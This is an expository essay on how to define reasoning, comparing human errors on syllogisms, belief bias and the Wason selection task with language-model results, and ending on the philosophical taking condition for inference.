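# What counts as reasoning in a machine: from error-free logic to a workable criterion

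## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Reasoning is the process of getting from premises or evidence to a conclusion. For most of history, only people and, more doubtfully, other animals were candidates for doing it. Since about 2020, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have solved word problems, written proofs and explained their answers in fluent prose, and companies now sell some of them as "reasoning models". People disagree about whether these models reason. Some of the disagreement is about the machines, but a good deal of it is about what "reasoning" means, because people who agree on everything a model did can still apply different standards for calling it reasoning.

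Suppose a pot of soup is on the stove, and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? People and language models both get this right. Now suppose the soup is on the table instead. It should keep cooling, yet people and models both often answer "warmer". In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday puzzles like this to 142 people and 46 language models, and the models tended to make mistakes on the same puzzles as the people. The strongest models did better than the people overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, compared with a human average of 71%.

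What would make us say that either the person or the model reasoned about the soup on the stove? They gave the same answers, so anyone who says that the person reasoned and then slipped, while the second puzzle showed that the model had only linked "stove" with "warmer", needs a reason other than the answers. Studdiford and Lupyan think both rely heavily on pattern matching, which means responding to the whole familiar scene instead of its abstract structure. They also acknowledge that the puzzles are somewhat ambiguous, so "warmer" may come from a sensible inference about the story. A listener may suppose that Ali turned on the stove to heat the soup, because otherwise there would be little reason to mention it.

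People and models do not always make the same kinds of mistakes. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the trick is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick by having him ride out on Monday, so that counting the days explains the story. Nine models, run without extended reasoning, solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, for which they kept inventing tricks. People found the altered ones easier. Yet people's and models' overall scores were within about two points of each other, so total accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

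### The vocabulary of logic

An inference is a single step of reasoning, good or bad. The oldest standard for judging inferences comes from logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as logically valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true, and as sound if it also has true premises.

The standard examples are syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises about classes. This valid one is adapted from the University of Colorado's *Validity and Soundness*: all philosophy courses are exciting; all logic courses are philosophy courses; so all logic courses are exciting. If the logic courses lie inside the philosophy courses (L ⊆ P), and those lie inside the exciting courses (P ⊆ E), then the logic courses must lie inside the exciting courses (L ⊆ E). If one philosophy course were dull, the first premise would be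 false, so the argument would be unsound but still valid.

The course notes *Philosophy 112* contain this invalid argument: some ducks are birds, and no birds are mammals, so no ducks are mammals. The premises and conclusion are all true, but the conclusion does not follow, because the premises would also hold in a world where some ducks were birds and other ducks were mammals. Someone who argued this way would reach a true belief by a bad inference, so a right answer does not guarantee good reasoning.

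Logical validity is a standard for deduction, and there are other kinds of reasoning. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the usual threefold division:

- Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are.
- Induction draws a general conclusion from particular cases: every pot left on this table has cooled, so pots left on tables cool.
- Abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain what someone has observed: the soup is hot, so it has probably been on the stove.

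Induction and abduction yield conclusions that are at best probable, and new information can overturn them. The pot argument is decent but logically invalid. A standard that required logical validity at every step would therefore rule out most of the reasoning people do in science and nearly all of what they do in daily life.

### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The network is a large web of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between them until it performs this task well. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model computes how probable each possible next token is: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", for example, it might give "be" the highest probability (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To write, the program picks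 a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on sample dialogues and on replies that people have ranked turns it into a chatbot.

A reasoning model has had an extra stage of training that teaches it to write intermediate text before it answers. Researchers call that text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It began in 2022 as a prompting technique, when people noticed that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic if asked to think step by step. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model trained to do this without being asked. The underlying mechanism is unchanged, so the trace becomes part of the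 input from which the network computes each later token, including those of the answer. The trace can thus hold partial results, and Millière and Buckner note that this lets a model solve problems with many dependent steps that it could not solve in a single pass through the network. Calling the text a reasoning trace does not establish that it records the steps that produced the answer, which has to be tested by experiment.

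### Competence and performance

Most people who get the question about the soup on the table wrong surely know that a stove does not heat a bowl across the kitchen. Cognitive scientists describe such cases by distinguishing competence from performance. Competence is an ability, and performance is what its owner does on a particular occasion, when memory, attention or the form of the task may interfere.

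The distinction makes it harder to infer competence from success, or a lack of competence from failure. A model may succeed without the competence because its training data contained the test questions (contamination) or because a surface cue happened to go with the right answer. It may also have the competence but fail because the task requires something unrelated. Millière and Buckner therefore treat performance as evidence of competence that further findings can defeat.

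Studdiford and Lupyan doubt that the distinction excuses their human participants' errors. They tested 70 more people, asked each of them the missed questions again, and found that a person who had missed a question once was much more likely to miss it again. Some defended their wrong answers. This is evidence against momentary inattention as the whole explanation, but it does not show that people lack the competence, since an error can persist even when someone knows better. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Studdiford and Lupyan also grant that people can step back and see this kind of mistake. Their example is another of the puzzles, in which someone north of a painting turns around and people wrongly conclude that this person is now south of it. The harder problem is applying the distinction fairly. If any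 human failure can be excused as "only a performance error", the excuse is no longer a hypothesis about people. And if models are never allowed the same excuse, the result of the comparison is decided before the test is run.

### What reasoning is and what shows it

A criterion for reasoning defines what counts as reasoning, while evidence helps to show that reasoning took place. An atomic number of 79, for example, is what makes a metal gold, while its colour, density and resistance to most acids are evidence that it is gold. People arguing about AI often confuse the two. They report a benchmark score, the percentage of right answers on a fixed set of questions, and then treat the score as reasoning itself instead of as evidence of reasoning.

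Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, object that this confuses a process with its product. Mondorf and Plank likewise separate how a system reaches its conclusions from how often the conclusions are right. It is easy to make the same mistake about a reasoning trace. If reasoning required writing out steps, a person who works something out in silence would not be reasoning. Yet psychologists sometimes ask subjects to think aloud in order to study reasoning that is otherwise hidden. A trace, a correct answer and a finding about a model's internal workings are all at most evidence of reasoning, though the last may be better evidence.

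### No agreed definition

Unlike gold, reasoning has no settled criterion, and the people who have surveyed its definitions acknowledge this. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) begins by observing that the term's precise meaning is often unclear. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) sets out two descriptions and three definitions from philosophy and logic, finds the logical definition too narrow, and adopts the other two, one for reasoning about what to believe and one for reasoning about what to do. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) examined an influential survey by Huang and Chang, which defines reasoning as logical and systematic thought but later includes an informal kind that relies on intuition and experience. He concluded that the word's meaning "is not clear at all". Lawrence and Maasch quote Merriam-Webster's definition, which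 is circular because it defines reasoning as the use of reason.

Mondorf and Plank define reasoning very broadly, as drawing conclusions from available information. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* similarly defines it as drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses an even broader definition that includes intuitive judgement and physical interaction with the world. By any of these definitions, a person who answers "warmer" at a glance in the soup example has plausibly reasoned, even if the soup is on the table rather than the stove and the answer is wrong.

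Narrower definitions lead to different conclusions. Quanta Magazine describes the basic procedure as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another, which would exclude the wrong answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts and calls answers that come straight from association "comprehension", which would presumably include the glance at the stove. Lawrence and Maasch require what they call process validity, meaning that every step is the exact application of a rule, and they deny that search is necessary. AI researchers are also split on the role of search. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by Lawrence and Maasch, 44.7% agreed that reasoning involves a search process.

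Some of the confusion comes from changes in how the field describes its models. Højer traces how it went from calling GPT-3 a "few-shot learner" in 2020 to calling its successors "reasoners", largely because of what their output looked like. He would prefer "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample rather than the logician's sense of a single step. Quanta Magazine recalls that the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised this kind of labelling in 1976, warning that a programmer who names a routine "UNDERSTAND" has assumed that it understands without showing that it does.

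Better definitions would not settle the whole disagreement, because it is partly about facts. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who admires the result, suspects that such models do what he calls approximate retrieval, which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. Both men accept the proof but disagree about what happened inside the machine.

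### Understanding and consciousness

People who ask whether a machine reasons often also ask whether it understands and whether it is conscious. Understanding is, roughly, a grasp of what one's thoughts or words are about. Consciousness is having experiences at all. In humans, both accompany reasoning so regularly that people can easily assume the three always occur together, and Interconnects remarks on how naturally people tie their own reasoning to consciousness and free will.

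Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists think much human reasoning happens unconsciously. If that is right, a step does not have to be conscious to count as reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch state expressly that they do not infer understanding or consciousness from reasoning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) treats what reasoning models do as a limited form of reasoning, a subset of the fuller processes that people go through. Understanding is harder to set aside than consciousness, because some philosophers hold that a thinker reasons only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion, and that looks like a modest kind of understanding. If they are right, the definition of reasoning has to include this kind of understanding, with an argument for including it.

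### Three ways a standard can fail

With so many definitions on offer it helps to know what would disqualify one.

A standard for reasoning can be so strict that people fail it. Bhatt (2025) proposes that a system reasons about a class of problems only if it produces a correct solution from any logically equivalent version of a problem. People do not meet this standard, since they find the same logical puzzle easier when it concerns under-age drinkers than when it concerns letters and numbers. A definition under which nobody has ever reasoned about such puzzles describes something other than what we ordinarily call reasoning.

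In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every possible conversation in a giant database and replies to each remark by finding the matching string. It would converse intelligently without working anything out, yet any standard that requires only right answers would count this machine as reasoning. Millière and Buckner point out that actual language models are different, since they produce text that is not in their training data and their capacity to memorise is limited. Block's machine is still a useful test of definitions. Bhatt's condition, taken alone, has the awkward result of passing a large enough lookup table while failing every human being.

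A standard can also be impossible to test. One philosophical definition that Lawrence and Maasch examine requires the reasoner to be "responsibly guided" by her assessment of her reasons. That may be true of good reasoners, but it gives an experimenter nothing to measure. Lawrence and Maasch warn that claims about reasoning are unfalsifiable when nobody says what would count for or against them. Their own "reasoning zombie" is a system that behaves like a reasoner but lacks the inner mechanism. An imperfect zombie would eventually behave differently from a reasoner, but a perfect one never would, so no behavioural test could detect it. A standard meant to exclude it would need some way of looking inside the system.

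One obvious repair is to require higher accuracy, but that would exclude more people and still admit the table, which never errs. Another is to consider the process that produces the answers. That would exclude the table, but it requires specifying which process counts and how an observer could tell that it had occurred.

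## Why a standard of never making a logical error excludes people

The highest accuracy anyone could demand of a reasoner is that it never make a logical error. Few people would defend that as a definition, but something close to it is at work when a critic offers a single blunder by a chatbot as proof that the chatbot does not reason. The argument against it is short:

1. A system reasons only if every inference it makes is logically correct.
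2. People make some inferences that are logically incorrect.
3. So people do not reason.
4. But people do reason.
5. So step 1 is false.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps and contradicts step 4. Anyone who wants to keep the standard therefore has to reword it, deny that people err, or deny that people reason.

Denying that people reason is consistent but pointless. If no detective, judge or mathematician has ever reasoned, then a chatbot's failure to reason does not distinguish it from them. A more tempting response is to apply the standard to each occasion instead of to the whole system, so that people reason when they make no logical error and do something else when they make one. Whether that works depends on how the errors come about. Denying that people err is more defensible than it may sound, because several philosophers and psychologists have argued that much of what looks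 like error in the laboratory is not error.

### Errors with syllogisms

Each of a syllogism's two premises can take one of four forms (all, some, no, some are not), and the terms can be arranged in four ways, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pairs of premises. Assuming that things of every kind mentioned exist, 27 of the pairs yield a conclusion linking the two terms the premises don't share. For the other 37, the correct answer is that nothing follows. *Theories of the Syllogism* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) combined six sets of results in which American and Italian students drew their own conclusions from all 64 pairs.

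Accuracy on the 27 valid problems ranged from 90% down to 1%. In the hardest problem, with words in place of letters, all the bakers are artists and none of the chemists is a baker. Most people concluded that none of the chemists is an artist, but a chemist could be an artist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some of the artists, namely the bakers, are not chemists. On the problems with no valid conclusion, accuracy ranged from 76% down to 12%. Over and Evans, in *Human Reasoning*, give an everyday version of the hardest of these: some scientists are astronomers, all psychologists are scientists, so some psychologists are astronomers. The conclusion may well be true, but it does not follow, because the astronomers might all be among the other scientists.

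These errors follow a regular pattern, so they aren't lapses of attention. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found that the order of difficulty of the valid problems was much the same in all six sets of results (a coefficient of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Individuals differed greatly, though. In two groups of 20 students, the best student drew 85% of the valid conclusions and the worst drew 15%.

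People also did better than chance on both the valid and the invalid problems. Over and Evans describe a 1999 experiment in which people judged whether given conclusions had to be true. They accepted about 72% of those that did, 45% of those that were merely possible, and 10% of those that were impossible. So people are sensitive to logic but also make many logical mistakes, which is what steps 2 and 4 of the argument depend on.

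### Errors caused by belief

People also tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students short passages containing syllogisms, told them to assume that everything in the passage was true, and asked whether a conclusion followed. One argument was that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. This is invalid, because the premises leave open that the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. Most of the students still accepted the argument, whose conclusion is easy to believe because everyone knows of other addictive things.

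The percentages of people who accepted each kind of conclusion were:

| Experiment | People | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, people accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. In the second, a group that saw only the premises, without the surrounding passages, showed the same bias, so the passages were not the cause. For the third, the experimenters rewrote the instructions to stress that "yes" meant the conclusion followed logically from the passage alone, and the bias remained.

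Evans and colleagues also recorded what many of the participants said about their answers. Six people in the second experiment accepted an argument that was both invalid and unbelievable, so they had no reason to accept it from either logic or belief. All six had referred to both premises, and none had mentioned anything irrelevant. The experimenters' simplest interpretation was that these people had set their beliefs aside and reasoned badly from the premises. Such reports can be rationalisations, and six is a small number, but these cases are hard to reconcile with the view that people who make a logical error are not reasoning.

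Applying the standard occasion by occasion raises a more general difficulty. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe a theory on which people solve a syllogism by imagining a small situation that fits the premises and reading a conclusion off it. Careful people then look for a second situation that fits the premises but not the conclusion. In one study, three participants hardly ever replied that nothing followed and apparently never looked for a second situation. If that is what they were doing, their method gives the right answer when the premises allow only one kind of situation and can give a wrong one when they allow more. Under the reworded standard, they would count as reasoning on the first kind of problem but not on the second, although they did the same thing both times.

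### The selection task

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known problem in the psychology of reasoning. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

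The answer is the D and the 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. The 3 is irrelevant, since the rule does not say what must be behind a 3. Most people choose the D alone or the D and the 3. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) analysed 228 experiments and reported how often people made each of the four most common selections. With abstract rules like this one, the correct pair made up 19% of those selections. It made up 29% for rules about everyday matters and 64% for rules about what people are permitted to do, such as a minimum age for drinking beer.

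Those figures leave out everyone who made a less common selection, so the share of all participants who were right must be lower. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) cites a study in which five of 128 university students solved an abstract version. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people solved it. Stich also reports that when experimenters uncovered the neglected card and it broke the rule, many participants agreed that the rule was false but still insisted that they had not needed to see that card.

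### Are they really errors?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments like these could not show ordinary people to be irrational. He reasoned that we accept a principle of logic because it systematises our intuitions about which particular arguments are good, and that a theory of human reasoning competence has to predict those same intuitions. Since the norm and the competence are both based on these intuitions, the competence cannot fall short of the norm. He concluded that the mistakes experimenters observe must be errors of performance.

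The envelope result supports Cohen's view, because people who could not apply a conditional rule at all would have failed that version too. But it also fits a pessimistic interpretation described in *Reason and Rationality*, that people lack the competence for a wide range of problems and rely on simple heuristics, which work in some settings and mislead in others. Someone who knows from experience how to catch a cheat might solve the envelope problem without understanding "if" in general.

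The argument against the strict standard does not depend on whether Cohen is right. He grants that people make mistakes, so his reply does not challenge step 2 as a claim about performance. It does offer defenders of the standard a different version, which requires flawless competence but allows errors in performance. People might meet that version, but critics could then no longer disqualify a language model by pointing to its mistakes, because those might also be errors of performance.

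Stich discusses a bolder defence, which he finds in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. On this view, we can describe someone as having beliefs only if we treat her as fully rational. A creature that inferred irrationally would therefore have no beliefs, and so would not be inferring, because inference produces new beliefs from old ones. This is the nearest thing in the literature to a principled case for step 1. Stich replies that we easily describe people with inconsistent beliefs. The participants in the selection task understood the problem, believed the wrong cards were the ones to turn, and vigorously defended that belief. He suggests that when we ascribe beliefs to someone, we assume only that she is like us, and we can easily imagine making those mistakes ourselves.

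Evolution does not guarantee good inference either. A rat that falls ill after eating something with a distinctive flavour will avoid that flavour, even if the illness began hours later and had another cause. Stich suspects that most illness in wild rats has nothing to do with distinctive food. If so, natural selection has given rats a way of forming beliefs (or something like beliefs) that is usually wrong, presumably because missing a meal does less harm than eating poison.

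A second group of critics says that psychologists have judged people by the wrong standard. The traditional experiments ask people to treat the premises as certain and ignore everything else they know. In ordinary life, premises are more or less probable, and ignoring what one knows would be foolish. Over and Evans describe a "new paradigm" in which the norm is Bayesian probability theory, which sets out how firmly to hold beliefs and how to revise them on new evidence. On this approach, the probability of "if p then q" is the probability of q given p, P(q | p), and someone who doubts the premises may reasonably doubt the conclusion.

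Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater used this approach in 1994 to defend the usual choices in the selection task. Suppose you want to know whether people who eat at a certain restaurant fall ill. It makes more sense to ask the few people who are ill where they ate than to ask the many who are well, most of whom have never been there. Choosing the 3 rather than the 7 is like asking the ill rather than the well. This is a good strategy for testing a general rule about a large population when the cases it concerns are rare. In the version that Ragni and colleagues describe, though, the rule covers only the four cards on the table, so the strategy suits a different question from the one the experimenter asked.

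The Bayesian reply removes some of the evidence for step 2, because some supposed errors are sensible judgements by the standard of probability theory. But people also violate probability theory, and those errors are further evidence for step 2. One of the theory's most basic rules is that a combination cannot be more probable than either of its parts (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). Stich reports an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed people personality sketches. When the sketch sounded like a Republican but not much like a lawyer, people rated the chance that the person was a Republican lawyer well above the chance that the person was a lawyer.

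Stenning and van Lambalgen, in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science*, think psychologists have widely misinterpreted the selection task because they have a mistaken picture of logic. Before people can reason from a problem, they have to work out what it means, and this takes reasoning too. A rule about beer tells people what they must do, so the only question is who is breaking it. A rule about letters and numbers is meant to describe the cards, and it may be false. Participants have to decide what would make it false, whether it allows exceptions, and whether to trust the experimenter, and those who decide differently are solving different problems.

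Stenning and Richard Cox have applied a similar idea to syllogisms, according to Khemlani and Johnson-Laird. When people are told that some A are B and some B are C, they often conclude that some A are C. This deduction is invalid, but the conclusion is reasonable if they treat the task as cooperative and look for the situation the speaker has in mind. The listener who assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the soup was doing something similar.

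Reinterpretation probably explains away many of the apparent errors in step 2, but it cannot easily account for the third belief-bias experiment, where the instructions said plainly what to do. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird object that the approach gives no way to tell a mistake from the correct use of an unusual logic, so no possible evidence could refute the claim that people never err. Reinterpretation also has trouble with a result about conditionals. When people are told that if the letter is A then the number is 4, and that the number is not 4, only about 60% accept that the letter is not A. Over and Evans point out that this inference is valid on every plausible reading of "if". The argument needs only some real errors, and it is hard to see how reinterpretation could explain away all of them.

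### Long chains of steps

Even someone who made no errors in a laboratory would be unlikely to avoid them for a lifetime. If each step of reasoning is right with probability p, independently of the others, then a chain of n steps contains no error with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%, and for 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000. Accuracy of 99.9% raises the chance for 1,000 steps to 37%, but for any p below 1 the chance falls towards zero as the chain gets longer.

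The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent. If they were instead concentrated in one chain out of every hundred, with every step in that chain wrong, 99% of chains would be perfect at the same average accuracy. Real errors tend to cluster, so 37% is an illustration, not a forecast for any particular reasoner. Even with clustering, a reasoner who is sometimes wrong will make an error somewhere over enough chains.

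Checking helps a good deal. If a reasoner catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that a 100-step chain has no remaining errors rises from 37% to about 90%. A second, independent check as good as the first would raise it to 99%. But the same person looking again in the same way is not an independent check, and Studdiford and Lupyan's participants tended to repeat their mistakes when asked the same questions again. Looking for a counterexample works better because it approaches the problem differently. For example, suppose more than half the people in a room speak English and more than half speak Spanish. When asked whether more than half must speak both, people often sketch a room of ten in which six speak English, six speak Spanish and only two speak both, and correctly answer no.

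A standard of never making a logical error handles self-correction badly. If a mathematician makes a false step and later repairs it, the standard implies she was not reasoning, even though finding the error may have been the best reasoning she did all week. Applying the standard only to the finished proof would count her as reasoning, but it would ignore how she reached the proof.

### Reasoning that is not deductive

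The standard excludes people because they make errors in deduction. It also fits induction and abduction badly, and Over and Evans say that most reasoning in science and everyday life takes place under uncertainty.

A doctor sees a patient with a fever and aches during a flu epidemic and diagnoses flu, but a test then shows malaria. If a logical error is any step whose conclusion could be false while its premises are true, she made one, and she would have made it even if the patient had had flu. Every diagnosis and every scientific generalisation would also be an error. If she made no logical error, because she never claimed that flu followed necessarily, then we can't use the standard to judge whether her inference was good. A doctor who diagnosed a broken leg from the same symptoms would also meet it, provided he called his diagnosis a guess. To distinguish the two doctors, we need to judge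 how well the evidence supports each diagnosis, which is a matter of degree.

The same words can be a fallacy or a decent inference depending on what the speaker claims for them. "If the soup has been on the stove, it is hot; it is hot; so it has been on the stove" affirms the consequent, arguing from "if P then Q" and Q to P. This is a fallacy if the speaker claims that the conclusion must follow, but ordinary abduction if the speaker offers it as the likeliest explanation of the heat. For this reason, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, suggest that it may be unfair to criticise language models for the biases they share with people on syllogisms. They converted a set of syllogisms into abductive problems to test the models on that kind of reasoning as well.

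Syllogisms cover only part of deduction. If more than half the people in a room are English and more than half are American, at least one person must be both. Most people can see that this inference is valid, but Khemlani and Johnson-Laird note that "more than half" cannot be expressed in first-order logic, the standard modern system, let alone in Aristotle's four forms of statement. Good performance on syllogisms is therefore evidence about a small and rather artificial part of reasoning, in both people and machines.

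### People and language models on syllogisms

Syllogisms do have the advantage of a century of human results for comparison. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that language models, like people, did better on logical problems when the right answer was believable. In 2024 Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues compared a family of Google models with people on syllogisms. The larger models were more accurate than both the smaller ones and the people, but they still made some characteristically human errors, such as being swayed by the order of the terms.

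Models have since improved a lot. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They adapted 40 from studies of people, then made versions with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", versions with the premises in the other order, and versions with both changes. The models only had to say whether each conclusion followed, so guessing would score about 50%. Six models scored above 95%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 99.6%. The weakest, a very small model, scored 51.9%.

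Poddar and colleagues tested no people, and judging a conclusion is easier than producing one, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those of Khemlani and Johnson-Laird. Still, no group of untrained people in these studies came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 99.6%. The strict standard would exclude Gemini too, because it got about eight of 1,920 answers wrong. Relaxing the standard just enough to allow those eight errors would admit Gemini but still exclude nearly all people.

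The results on belief bias are more mixed. Poddar and colleagues measured it by subtracting a model's accuracy where logic and belief conflict from its accuracy where they agree. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive gap. The average over all 14 was about 11 percentage points, but the four best models had gaps under 2 points. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, had the largest gap, at 47 points, which is similar to the human gaps of 39 to 65 points in the three experiments of Evans and colleagues.

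However, the resemblance may result from how the syllogisms were grouped. The nonsense syllogisms counted as unbelievable, and the totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" items were invalid, while 58 of the 78 "conflicting" items were valid. A program that always answered "incorrect" would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points, without using any beliefs about the subject matter. Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like that program, recognising only 16% of the valid syllogisms. It also gave the same verdict on the ordinary and nonsense versions of a syllogism 92% of the time, which would be surprising if such beliefs were driving its answers.

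None of this shows that models are free of belief bias. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when entrants in a competition had to separate content from formal reasoning in language models. One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), approached syllogisms with a neuro-symbolic method, which combines a neural network with explicit symbolic rules.

### Whether similar errors mean a similar process

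A model that made just the errors that people make might still work differently from them, so we should be cautious about concluding that it reasons if they do. For example, the program that always replies "incorrect" produces a human-looking gap by a method that no careful person uses.

Psychologists have proposed 12 theories of how people solve syllogisms, a number that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird call "a small disaster", and the proposed mechanisms have little in common. In some, people match the conclusion to the wording of the premises, in some they apply rules of inference, and in others they imagine situations. When Khemlani and Johnson-Laird tested seven of the theories against people's responses to the 64 problems, all seven made more correct predictions than incorrect ones. The theory based on imagined situations predicted 95% of the conclusions that people commonly drew, but also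 many that they did not. The best on balance, a theory based on re-reading the premises, made correct predictions for 84% of the possible responses. If psychologists cannot tell from the detailed pattern of human errors which process people use, a looser match between people and a model can hardly establish that the two share one.

Language models may also be imitating people. They learn from text that people wrote, including bad arguments, so a model might repeat a common fallacy because its conclusion appears often in that text, whatever process led people to it. A closer match between the model's errors and people's would be better evidence that it reasons as they do, especially if both made the same unusual errors on new problems and improved under the same changes to the task. Different errors would not prove that the model reasons differently from people, because people also differ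 from one another. The student who drew 85% of the valid conclusions and the one who drew 15% made different errors, and some people draw diagrams while others work in words.

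## What makes a change of belief an inference, good or bad

The students who concluded that none of the chemists is an artist were reasoning, even though they got it wrong. They took in two premises and worked out what seemed to follow. So correctness can't be what makes something reasoning, and a definition has to pick out something that good and bad reasoning share. Philosophers usually approach this by asking what makes a single step, in which one belief leads a person to another, an inference.

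One belief can cause another without the change being an inference. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) imagines a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought sets off the second by association. Suppose a woman has the same two thoughts in the same order, but reaches the second by applying a theory that the world contains a fixed amount of happiness, so if she has this much, other people must be going without. Her theory is silly, but she has made an inference. The man hasn't, even if he holds the same theory, because he didn't use it to reach the second thought.

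Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains, in which one belief causes another in the wrong way. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's that Boghossian repeats, a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, the coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. He did not infer the stain from Aline's presence. This chain is indirect, but one belief can also cause another directly without any inference. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, cites John Turri's example of a man called Wilt, whose belief that the lettuce has wilted directly causes him, through a fault in his brain, to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games.

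### Logic and changes of belief

*Change in View* (Harman 1986) identified the principles of reasoning with principles for revising beliefs and intentions, not with the principles of logic. It rejected the picture of reasoning behind the natural idea that an inference is an attempt to apply a rule of logic. Logic is about which statements follow from which, while reasoning changes what somebody believes, by removing old beliefs as well as adding new ones.

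Suppose you have had two coffees in a café and believe, from a glance at the menu, that each costs $450. It follows that you owe $900. Someone who believed whatever followed from her beliefs would believe that she owed $900. You would instead look at the menu again and find that you had missed a decimal point. Two coffees at $450 each still imply a bill of $900, but you have responded to that implication by giving up the premise about the price.

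Logic alone didn't lead you to reject the $450 price. A defender of logic could reply that you did follow a rule: if a coffee costs $450, I owe $900; I don't owe $900; so a coffee doesn't cost $450. That argument is valid, but so is the one that ends with a bill for $900, and you chose between them using what you know about cafés and about your own glances at menus.

Harman gave his reasons for separating logic from reasoning in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984). Even a harmless conclusion may not be worth drawing. Your beliefs about numbers imply that 5,000 is one more than 4,999, and something similar for every other whole number, but it would be foolish to fill your memory with such facts. Reason also doesn't always require consistency. A sensible person believes that at least one of her beliefs is false, so her beliefs cannot all be true. Harman thought that people reason well when they make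 their overall view more coherent and better at explaining things, while changing as little of it as they can. He suspected that logic has a special place in reasoning, but reported that his attempt to build a theory of that place had failed.

Harman's distinction rules out one way of defining inference, since a person can reason well without adding the beliefs that logic would let her add, but it does not settle what the depressed man lacks.

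### The taking condition

Boghossian starts with a remark by Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, that to infer is to judge something because we are aware of other truths that justify it. This definition would make bad reasoning impossible, because nobody can be aware of a justification that doesn't exist. Boghossian therefore requires only that the thinker take the premises to be true, take them to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. The woman at the party meets it because she takes her own happiness to be a sign of other people's misery, whereas the depressed man doesn't take his fun to show anything.

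His main argument for the condition is that reasoning is something a person does to find out what her beliefs support, not something that merely happens in her. He adds that the condition explains how two thinkers can intend different kinds of inference. A scientist may be untroubled to hear that her conclusion is only probable given her premises, but a mathematician should be worried, because she took her premises to guarantee the conclusion. The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but no ordinary person could infer it from them in one step, because nobody could see without a proof that the axioms support it.

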